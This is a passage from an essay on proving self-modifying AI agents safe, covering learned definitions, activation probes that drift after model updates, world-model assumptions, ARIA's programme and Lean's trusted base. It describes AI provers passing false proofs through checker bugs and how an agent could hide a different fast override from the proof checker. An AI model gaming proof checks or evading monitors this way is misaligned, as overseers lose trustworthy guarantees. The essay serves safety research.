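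The LessWrong page *ontology identification* makes the same point with an agent meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The example is deliberately simple, since diamond seems to have a crisp definition: carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. If the goal is for the agent's webcam to show pictures of diamonds, the agent can achieve it by controlling the webcam's input.

Another option is to forbid the agent to change its ontology. The page describes a hypothetical version of AIXI that can only consider universes made of classical atoms, the indivisible atoms of physics before the discovery of the nucleus. Its designers define diamond in terms of classical carbon atoms. That definition never changes, but it doesn't refer to anything that exists, because the real universe isn't made of classical atoms. Experiments soon produce results that no simple universe of this kind can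 explain. The simplest explanation the agent can still consider is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and nobody can say what that would lead it to do in the real one.

This is an extreme case, and forbidding a change of ontology is more reasonable for a narrow machine. The clinic could require the refrigerator's code to keep its one-temperature model, so that the old certificate would still mean what it always meant. But the vials at the top would still be at 11 °C, and the agent could not use the new sensors to detect this.

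### Learning from people what a term refers to

The agent might instead show people examples and learn the right definition from their answers. John Wentworth describes a difficulty with this in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values depend on latent variables, which are things in their picture of the world that they infer rather than observe directly. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. One world has a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it. The person ranks the two worlds about equally, although they would strongly prefer the one without the genocide if they knew about it. According to *the pointers problem distilled*, a summary of Wentworth's post, an AI that relies only on such rankings will optimise people's estimates of what they value instead of the thing itself.

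The same problem occurs on a small scale with the refrigerator. The nurses care whether the vaccine works, which they can't see. If the agent shows them a display that reads 5.0 °C, they will approve of a cabinet whose top zone is at 11 °C.

Better displays do not remove the problem if the examples are all alike. The next table shows which of four cabinet states pass under each of three definitions of a vial's temperature. A state passes if every vial is between 2 and 8 °C by that definition, assuming every zone contains vials.

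| Top, middle, bottom (°C) | Mean of the zones | Middle zone | The vial's own zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 9, 9, 9 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 9, 9, 3 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 11, 5, −1 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

If the clinic labels only states in which the air is well mixed, like the first two, all three definitions agree with every label, however many it adds. Labeling the third state rules out the mean, and labeling the fourth rules out both the mean and the middle zone. The method of asking users about examples on which candidate programs differ would also work here, but only if the right definition is among the candidates, and the table has no column for the temperature of the liquid inside a vial, which lags behind that of the surrounding air.

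There may also be cases where no right answer exists for the agent to learn. In *implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant points out that learning a boundary from labelled examples assumes that a true boundary exists beyond those examples. If it doesn't, a safety guarantee has nothing to refer to. Another replies that the true function could leave some questions unresolved, such as whether a diamond that someone takes apart into molecules and puts back together is still the same diamond. An agent that took this approach would have to recognise unresolved cases and avoid relying on them in a proof.

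### Specifications whose terms are neural networks

Some terms have no definition that anyone can write down. A self-driving car should slow down when a stop sign appears, but nobody can describe every possible stop sign in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second neural network supply the definition. If f is the network that drives the car and g is one that recognises stop signs, the specification for every camera image x is

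if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can try to prove that the driving network, f, slows the car whenever the sign-detecting network, g, outputs "yes". In the proof, "stop sign" means whatever makes g output "yes", so if g misses a faded sign, the proof does not guarantee that the car will slow down for it. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes.

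Since g takes the camera image as its input, retraining f does not affect what "stop sign" means. Retraining could affect the meaning if the definition depended on the internal state of the network that the agent is rewriting. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduces a specification language whose terms are concepts. The language interprets a concept through a map between the internal representations of the network being checked and those of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Retraining the checked network may change its representations, and the map may then no longer pick out the same concept.

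*Vehicle* (2024) describes a tool that lets people write specifications for neural networks in ordinary units such as metres instead of the numbers the network receives, which makes the specifications much easier to understand. Someone still has to define how metres correspond to the network's inputs and update that definition if a rewrite changes the inputs.

The clearest evidence on whether a language model represents concepts the same way after it changes comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input and outputs a score, such as the likelihood that a text contains personal information. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related concepts on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. He then froze the probes, changed the models in twelve ways and tested the probes again. He measured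 AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. The frequency of large drops also depended on the concept. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57.1% of cases, compared with 7.9% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

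In most cases the updated models still represented the concept. When Duan trained new probes on them, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. He also repaired old probes without labelled examples. He ran the same texts through the old and new versions of a model, used the pairs of internal states to fit a map from new to old, and applied the unchanged old probe to the mapped states. This is the same construction as de Blanc's U∘φ. The method repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if the probe recovered only half of the lost AUC or its AUC exceeded 0.70.

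Duan's map has an advantage over de Blanc's because each text gives it a matching pair of states, so it doesn't have to rely on structure alone. But the pairs still record only what the old model represented. In the refrigerator example, they would match each old reading of T with three new readings, and T would always equal the middle sensor's reading.

A good AUC is also not enough for a specification. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but a term in a specification has to be true or false of each case, which requires a threshold. Suppose three harmless texts score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful ones score 5 and 6, and the probe flags anything that scores 4 or more. If an update adds 2 to every score, the AUC is still perfect, but the probe now flags two of the three harmless texts.

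*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports this effect in real models. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the probes had gone stale.

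Using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase, where most of the failures had occurred. Mapping new internal states to old ones worked less well. With one common fitting method, the rate remained more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in every case tested. Even after a successful reset, the probe may flag different prompts than before. If so, a proof that the agent refuses every flagged prompt would still be valid, but it would cover a different set of prompts.

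Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, may also change how the model represents concepts. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested probes that detect which task a text has assigned to which name. They followed models through several kinds of further training, including reinforcement learning, and found that a frozen probe's accuracy changed differently from that of a probe refitted at each stage. A change in a frozen probe's accuracy therefore does not by itself show how well a new probe could detect the concept.

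Other results are more reassuring. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked the directions that represent individual concepts inside a model during 200 steps of reinforcement learning. For the concepts it plots at one layer, the cosine distance between the old and new directions was between 0.018 and 0.033, a small rotation of about 11 to 15 degrees. However, the scores along a direction can shift even when the direction barely changes, and this can affect which scores pass a threshold.

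Two other approaches try to limit the damage. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe an internal state by its similarity to a set of reference examples, called anchors. Probes with a global set of anchors lost at most 0.4 points on average under quantization. Fine-tuning was harder to handle, and probes with local anchors did better than ordinary ones on a model with 3 billion parameters but worse on one with 7 billion. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) instead changes the training by penalising a model for adding or removing internal features, which discourages a change of ontology without forbidding it. The model kept more of its old features than with an ordinary penalty on the size of the change, and mostly adjusted how much weight each one had.

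Most of these probes were not designed to serve as terms in a proof, and the models were small by current standards. The results are still a good reason to measure again after every retraining. A statistical guarantee from before the change usually does not carry over. For example, *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) sets the thresholds of its learned terms with conformal prediction, a method that guarantees reliability if new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Scores from a retrained network are generally not exchangeable with calibration scores from the old one.

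### Asking for approval of a new definition

The designers could require someone to approve a new definition, as with any other change to the agent. The certificate would list each term whose definition has changed, give the old and new definitions, and show some situations where other plausible definitions would give different answers. For the refrigerator, a nurse at the clinic would see "temperature of a vial: previously T, now the mean of three zones", along with an example in which the zones are at 11, 5 and −1 °C, and could reject the change in a few seconds.

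One of the two objections *ontology identification* raises to asking the programmers is that the agent also needs a definition of "programmer". If its old model describes programmers as collections of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask. This objection is serious for an agent that rebuilds its whole model of the world. It matters less if the approval step is fixed software that the agent can't rewrite and that waits for a signature from the clinic's computer.

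The other objection is that a new definition can settle a question about values that nobody has considered. An agent that doesn't know about neutrons has no reason to distinguish carbon-12 from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons. Once it learns about them, it has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The page compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, even if its author was only trying to describe the same people more precisely. Whoever approves a new definition therefore has to check the translation and also make a decision that the old goal did not contain.

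A designer can avoid choosing a definition of temperature if one program can meet the specification under every plausible definition. This is possible for the refrigerator's temperature limits, because if every zone is between 2 and 8 °C, then so are the mean and the middle zone. But suppose the specification also says that the agent must discard any vial that has been above 8 °C and keep all the rest. When the zones are at 11, 5 and −1 °C, the agent must discard the vials at the top if the definition uses each vial's own zone, but must keep them if it uses the mean. No program can do both, so the clinic has to choose a definition.

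Such decisions may also come up more often than the examples from physics suggest. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. A self-modifying agent constantly looks for efficient representations, so its designers may have to approve new definitions even when it has learned nothing new about the world.

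## Checking the proof's assumptions about the environment

A nurse holds the refrigerator door open while she checks the labels on a delivery. The certificates for the old code and for the rewrite with the 7.5 °C threshold both assume that leakage adds at most 0.5 °C a minute. Suppose that is true with the door shut, but opening it raises leakage to 2 °C a minute. The compressor removes only 1.5 °C a minute, so the cabinet warms whatever the controller does, by 2 °C a minute with the compressor off and 0.5 °C a minute with it on.

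The table shows both programs running from several starting temperatures, again treating the cabinet as having a single temperature T. The door opens just as the controller takes a reading.

| Minutes since the door opened | Old code from 4.9 °C | Old code from 5.4 °C | Rewrite from 6.0 °C | Rewrite from 7.4 °C | Rewrite from 7.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9, compressor off | 5.4, on | 6.0, off | 7.4, off | 7.5, on |
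| 1 | 6.9, on | 5.9, on | 8.0, on | 9.4, on | 8.0, on |
| 2 | 7.4, on | 6.4, on | 8.5, on | 9.9, on | 8.5, on |
| 3 | 7.9, on | 6.9, on | 9.0, on | 10.4, on | 9.0, on |
| 4 | 8.4, on | 7.4, on | 9.5, on | 10.9, on | 9.5, on |

The worst starting point for the old code is just below 5 °C, because the compressor then stays off for the first minute. Even so, T is below 8 °C after three minutes. The best starting points for the rewrite are 6.0 and 7.5 °C, and from both, T reaches 8 °C after one minute and 8.5 °C after two. Under the rewrite, T therefore exceeds 8 °C within two minutes from any starting point in its range. If the nurse needs 90 seconds, the vaccine stays within its limits under the old code but not under the rewrite.

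Neither program has a bug, and both certificates remain valid. Each proves that T stays between 2 and 8 °C if leakage is at most 0.5 °C a minute, so neither applies when leakage is 2 °C a minute. In Zave and Jackson's formula, the code still meets the specification, S, but the assumption about the environment, W, is false.

W was also false before the rewrite. Nurses had been opening the door for years, but the old code had still kept the vaccine cold. That record shows only that the old code could cope with a wrong leakage figure, though a reviewer could easily take it as evidence that the figure was right.

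### Why a rewrite is more likely to fail

The old code could handle leakage above the assumed maximum because it left a safety margin. Even if leakage were 1.5 °C a minute all day, three times that maximum, the cabinet would stay below 6.5 °C. The rewrite has no such margin, because the agent chose the highest threshold that the proof allows. With leakage of only 0.6 °C a minute, a cabinet at 7.45 °C would reach 8.05 °C.

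Safety margins tend to use energy, time or money, so the most economical program that an agent can prove safe is often at the limit of what the assumptions allow. An agent that rewrote the code only to make it shorter would have no reason to move the threshold.

A rewrite can also put the agent in conditions where nobody has tested the model. Suppose engineers measured the compressor's cooling rate of 1.5 °C a minute while the old code kept the cabinet between 3.5 and 5.5 °C. The rewrite keeps it between 6 and 8 °C. The rate may well be the same in that range, but the engineers have no data to show it.

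People may also behave differently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without the test driver intervening. That suggests a low failure rate, but the estimate may stop being valid if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. In the clinic, a nurse who has always seen about 5 °C on the display might see 7.8 °C and open the door to see what is wrong. The rewrite would then have caused an event that its certificate assumes will not happen.

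The same paper gives a simple way to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a program that someone has proved safe for n steps should be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the chance that leakage exceeds 0.5 °C in any minute is one in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the probability that the specification holds all year is at least 0.999999^525,600, or about 59%. If the door is open two minutes a day on average, ε is 1/720, and the lower bound for a single day is only about 14%.

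The bound is the same for the old code and the rewrite because it counts every error in the model as a failure, however well the program handles it. In practice the old code would do much better than 14%. The rewrite might do worse than the bound suggests if people estimated ε from the old code's records and the nurses then began opening the door more often.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. One crew member and one passenger died. The details here come from the official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

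Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 slows down with thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift. Deploying either in flight could be disastrous, so the aircraft's software keeps them locked until it detects a landing. The software unlocked the reversers only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. It unlocked the spoilers only under the same condition or when wheel speed was above 72 knots on both sides.

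The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind, but by the time they landed the wind had shifted to an 18-knot tailwind, above the 10-knot limit for landing. The right wheels touched down first, and the aircraft was moving so fast that lift from its wings kept the left shock absorber from compressing for another nine seconds.

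| Time | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right landing gear registers contact |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Crew sets the reverser levers to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left landing gear registers contact, unlocking spoilers and reversers |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully deployed |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

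The wheel-speed condition did not unlock the spoilers any earlier. The report says the tyres were probably sliding on water from the start, which may be why. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, began to work about four seconds after the left gear registered contact.

The nine seconds probably mattered. The aircraft decelerated at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared during the rollout. If it had slowed at that rate from the first contact, when it was moving at 87.5 metres per second, it would have stopped after 87.5² / (2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 m, roughly 200 m before the end of the runway. This is a rough estimate, because braking might have been weaker at the higher speed.

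The spoilers and reversers unlocked when their conditions were met, as the designers had specified, and nothing in the report points to a software fault. The design relied on the assumption that an aircraft on the runway soon has its weight on both sets of wheels. That is true of most landings, but it was false for nine seconds on this one, and the crew could not override the lock.

The accident had other causes too. The commission lists the crew's decisions first, because they continued a fast landing with too much tailwind when they could still have gone around for another attempt. It also names the aircraft's design as a contributing factor, along with a manual that gave too little information about how extra speed lengthens a landing.

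These factors were also connected. The crew flew fast and banked because of the bad weather, which made it more likely that the shock absorbers would compress late. The same weather had made the runway slippery, so the assumption failed when the aircraft most needed its brakes. A formula that multiplies small chances of failure as if they were unrelated can miss such a connection. At the clinic, the door probably stays open longest during deliveries, when there is the most vaccine to lose.

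### Whether a proof can cover the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to use proofs to make AI safe in the physical world. They argue that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely enough for this. An untrusted AI could propose an action along with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple checker could verify the proof. The hardware would not act without a verified proof. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences proven safe, and a drone would not fly without a proof of safety.

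Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed safety, citing Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, it must fail in some model of the axioms. Since computers have only finitely many states, they conclude that there must be an actual way to violate the property, which a sufficiently capable AI might find.

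This reasoning works for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but not for a refrigerator, because the model in which the property fails may not be the real world. Without an assumption about heat leakage, nobody can prove that the vaccine stays cold, because the axioms allow a cabinet that warms by 50 °C a minute, even if the clinic's cabinet could never warm that fast. Conversely, the rewrite has a proof, yet the vaccine still gets too warm. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this difficulty. Their open problems include bounding the error that arises when a computation stands in for a physical system.

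Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, make the model of the world a separate component. Their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model

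The world model should include every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks ways of obtaining a world model from Level 0, where the assumptions are only implicit in the training data, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds and no model is needed. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited a causal model, possibly written with an AI's help. The refrigerator's model comes closest to this level. An audit would catch the open door only if one of the experts thought of it.

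Human behaviour is hard to predict, so they suggest a model that allows a set of behaviours and a proof that covers every one of them. If the refrigerator's model allows the nurse to leave the door open forever, no program can pass, because the temperature T keeps rising even with the compressor on. A narrower model might allow her to leave the door open for up to two minutes, after which it stays shut for at least five. In the worst case, T starts just below a threshold of t degrees, rises by 2 °C with the compressor off and then by 0.5 °C with it on. Since t + 2.5 can be at most 8, the highest threshold with a proof is 5.5 °C, so the old code passes and the rewrite fails.

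This model is clearly better, but the agent would still try to save electricity, so it would now propose the new limit of 5.5 °C. If a nurse then held the door open for three minutes, T could reach 8.5 °C.

Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate models for the risks that matter most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a tool for testing programs, says he likes formal verification but that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

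Critics also point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by certain design errors in its onboard software. They did not try to prove that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed. The proof covered only a small part of what had to go right for the landing to succeed.

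One reply is that the proofs can be about something narrower. Proving that a machine cannot synthesise any sequence on a list of known pathogens does not require simulating a human body. This is a good answer to the objection that such proofs are impossible, but the proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. The refrigerator involves the same trade-off. Proving that the compressor is on whenever the reading is at least 5 °C requires no assumption about leakage, but it does not guarantee that the clinic has usable vaccine.

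Another disagreement is about physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate in some domains, and that the specification could require the system to stay within them. They also accept that perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. I expect most errors in practical models to involve facts that physics doesn't settle, as in the refrigerator example, where opening a door violates no physical law.

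They have two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But an AI needs to predict only what its chosen plan will do, while a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen. An AI could also have an accurate model that no person can check, or cause harm by accident because its model is wrong.

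Their second reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and they at least state theirs. This is a strong argument against relying only on tests, which means assuming that future conditions will resemble the test conditions. It justifies writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

Engineers can sometimes make an assumption true by changing the world. Supporters of provably safe systems stress that they want to design systems that are easy to verify, rather than verify whatever already exists. The clinic could fit a spring that shuts the refrigerator door within a minute. The highest threshold with a proof would then be 6 °C, and the proof would depend on the spring instead of the nurses. This plan is realistic for much of engineering, but less promising when the assumption concerns human biology or what people believe.

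### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original 2024 plan was for AI to control physical systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

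The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he had expected, so he saw less need to train specialised models and dropped that work. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to software tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled its planned second call for projects that combine software with physical systems, and made cybersecurity the main application.

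Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, now a technical advisor, as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the revised plan of May 2026, which also gives up on a timely international consensus about gatekeepers and aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offers further teams £2.5–3.5 million each, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

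ARIA says it made the change because AI is progressing quickly and cyber defence is urgent. ARIA does not report that modelling the physical world proved impossible, so the change is not evidence that the critics are right. But the programme will no longer run the large demonstration that might have answered their criticism. Its earlier projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their planned end, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices.

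Cybersecurity is a more favourable setting for proofs, because much of a program's environment is other software, whose exact text is available. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a program could still send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server, and no proof about the program would rule that out unless it included a model of the server.

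### Listing the assumptions and measuring the margins

Ammann notes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine these most carefully. For each assumption, a reviewer can ask where the figure came from and under what conditions it holds. For example, "Leakage through the walls and door is at most 0.5 °C a minute" seems to cover an open door, but adding "measured overnight with the door shut" makes it clear that the figure may not hold when the door is open.

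A list of assumptions can't include one that nobody has noticed. It also doesn't distinguish the two versions of the refrigerator's code, because their certificates rely on the same assumptions. To do that, the reviewer has to measure how wrong each assumption could be before the specification fails, by repeating the proof with worse and worse figures until it no longer works. Each row of the next table changes one figure and keeps the others as they are in the certificate.

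| Assumption | Certificate | Limit for the old code | Limit for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest leakage, °C a minute | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Weakest compressor, °C removed a minute | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strongest compressor, °C removed a minute | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| How much warmer the vials can be than the reading, °C | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| How much colder the vials can be than the reading, °C | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

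The rewrite has no margin against extra leakage or a sensor that reads too low. It has more margin than the old code against getting too cold, so a clinic worried mainly about freezing might prefer it. A reviewer who saw only the two certificates would not know about this tradeoff.

The designers can also build a margin into the proof. If they require it to hold for leakage of up to 1.5 °C a minute, the highest possible threshold is 6.5 °C. The agent will presumably choose that threshold, but it now allows for three times the cabinet's normal leakage. The agent saves less electricity than it would without the margin.

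Separate margins can be misleading if several assumptions fail together. The old code can tolerate leakage of 1.5 °C a minute, or vials 2.5 °C warmer than the reading, but with both at once the vials could reach almost 9 °C. A margin also doesn't show how large an error to expect. The open door leaks 2 °C a minute, which exceeds even the old code's limit. The old code keeps the vials safe during a delivery only because the nurse closes the door in time, so the reviewer should also ask how long each version can keep them safe after an assumption fails.

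### Monitoring the assumptions and falling back

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that assumptions may hold only some of the time, and they want the relevant parts of a world model to be open to monitoring while the system runs. The refrigerator can estimate leakage from its own readings. Leakage over the past minute is the rise in T if the compressor was off, or the change in T plus 1.5 °C if it was on. An estimate above 0.5 °C means an assumption has failed.

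Suppose the door opens when T is 4.9 °C under the old code. A minute later the reading is 6.9 °C, the monitor raises an alarm, and the nurse has at least two minutes to shut the door before the vaccine gets too warm. If T is 7.4 °C under the rewrite, the next reading is 9.4 °C, and the alarm comes too late.

A switch on the door could detect the problem at once and turn on the compressor. This would leave at least five minutes before T reached 8 °C under the old code, but almost no time under the rewrite if T was already just below 8 °C. A monitor therefore can't replace a margin, because any response takes time.

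A monitor can also miss a failure. If the sensor starts to read 1 °C too low, T still rises and falls at the normal rate, so the leakage estimate stays normal while the vials are too warm. Monitors also depend on their own assumptions. The lock on the A320's spoilers and reversers was a run-time check of whether the aircraft was on the ground, and in Warsaw that check was wrong for nine seconds.

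When a monitor detects a failure, the system needs a safe response. Ammann describes a design in which engineers certify the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. Certifying each part separately is not enough, because the backup may take over in a state it would never have reached by itself. For instance, the refrigerator might switch back to its old code when it detects an open door. The old code would usually have at least three minutes to act before the refrigerator got too warm, but if it takes over at 7.9 °C, it has only 12 seconds.

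The proof for the backup also can't use the assumption that has just failed. With the door open, no controller can keep the vaccine cold for long, so the backup has to call for help. It could run the compressor continuously in the meantime, but if the alarm is false and the door is shut, this could cool the cabinet from 5 to 2 °C in two minutes.

The commission in Warsaw faced a similar choice. It recommended that Airbus study whether crews could use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the software's conditions were not met. Such an override might have helped on that landing, but it would also let crews deploy them in the air by mistake.

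Some systems have a state that is safe whatever has gone wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro describe hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that a thief can't get them. They add that an attacker could trigger the erasure deliberately to disable the hardware. The refrigerator doesn't have a safe state even in this limited sense, because the vaccine gets too warm if the compressor stays off and too cold if it stays on. Its backup has to keep switching the compressor on and off, which requires a temperature reading that is still reliable.

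## Checking the proof tools and the machine

Suppose the refrigerator's runtime, the software that runs the agent's program, stores each temperature reading in one byte, as a whole number of twentieths of a degree. The byte can hold −128 to 127, which covers −6.4 to 6.35 °C. At 6.4 °C the number should be 128, but it wraps around to −128, and the program reads −6.4 °C. The old code keeps the cabinet below 5.5 °C, so nobody has seen this happen. The rewrite leaves the compressor off until the reading reaches 7.5 °C. No reading can be that high, so the compressor never starts and the vaccine warms to room temperature.

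The proof about the rewrite is still valid, because numbers don't wrap around in the logic it uses. It assumes that the machine runs the program as the logic describes and that the checker accepts only valid proofs. The checker, compiler, runtime and hardware that a proof assumes to be correct are its trusted base.

### What has to be trusted

Much of the recent evidence concerns Lean, the proof language from earlier sections. *Trust*, a guide to Lean's proof checking, separates trust in a proof from trust in a running program. Believing a theorem requires trusting Lean's logic, the hardware and operating system, and the kernel, a small program that checks every step of a finished proof. It doesn't require trusting the software that found the proof, because the kernel checks that software's output. Believing that a compiled program behaves as the theorem says also requires trusting the compiler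 from Lean to C, the compiler from C to machine code, and any overrides. An override is code, often written in C, that runs in place of a function's Lean definition.

Trusting the logic is the smallest of these demands. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a proof of a claim such as "no run of this program ever breaks the rule" can be trusted as long as the logic is free of contradictions. If the proved claim were false, some run would break the rule after a finite number of steps, and the logic could prove this by working through those steps, so it would prove both the claim and its negation. But the paper adds that the theorem is about a model of execution, and the one-byte fault lies in the difference between that model and the machine.

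### Why a self-modifying agent strains the trusted base

An agent that keeps proposing rewrites until the checker accepts one is searching for anything that passes, whereas someone who writes a proof by hand usually wants it to be valid. If a bug makes a false proof easier to find than a real one, the agent may well find the bug, even if it does not intend to deceive anyone.

Language models trained to write Lean proofs have already produced incomplete proofs that Lean accepted. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in the part of Lean that processes proof scripts could let such proofs pass. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports at least three of them among the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) audited proofs for 659 competition problems by listing the axioms that each proof used. A 7-billion-parameter version of the same model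 seemed to solve 13 problems with a small search budget, but only 9 of those solutions passed the audit. With a larger budget, the count fell from 18 to 10. A method that guided the search with rewards produced more false proofs than ordinary sampling did, 7 more with the small budget and 11 more with the larger one.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* predicts that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. This evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because two other models in the audit produced no false proofs of this kind. Even so, Lean's official manual, The Lean Language Reference, includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the category of "malicious" proofs in *Validating a Lean Proof*.

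A self-modifying agent may also be able to change the layers below the proof. Overrides are an easy way to do this, because programmers use them to make code faster, which is often the agent's goal too. The agent could prove a theorem about a slow function and attach a fast replacement that behaves differently. The kernel would check the slow function while the machine ran the fast one. Listing the theorem's axioms would not reveal the replacement, because the theorem doesn't depend on it.

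An agent that submits a Lean proof can include arbitrary code in it, which runs while Lean processes the proof. The Lean manual warns that a determined attacker could use this to compromise the computer, after which no check run on it can be trusted.

### The lean-zip experiment

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, states that

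decompress(compress(d, l)) = d

for every compression level l and every sequence of bytes d shorter than 1 GB (1024³ bytes). So anyone who compresses a file below that size and decompresses the result gets the same file back.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip that April. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not give up early on seeing that the code was verified, and then gave the code to a Claude agent. Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to look for crashes and memory errors. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105,823,818 runs in total, and wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

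It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere. One was a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, meaning that data could spill out of the memory set aside for it. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and the sum is then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23

The number 2⁶⁴ + 23 doesn't fit in 64 bits, so it wraps around to 23. The Lean 4 runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the incoming data overwrites the memory next to them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault.

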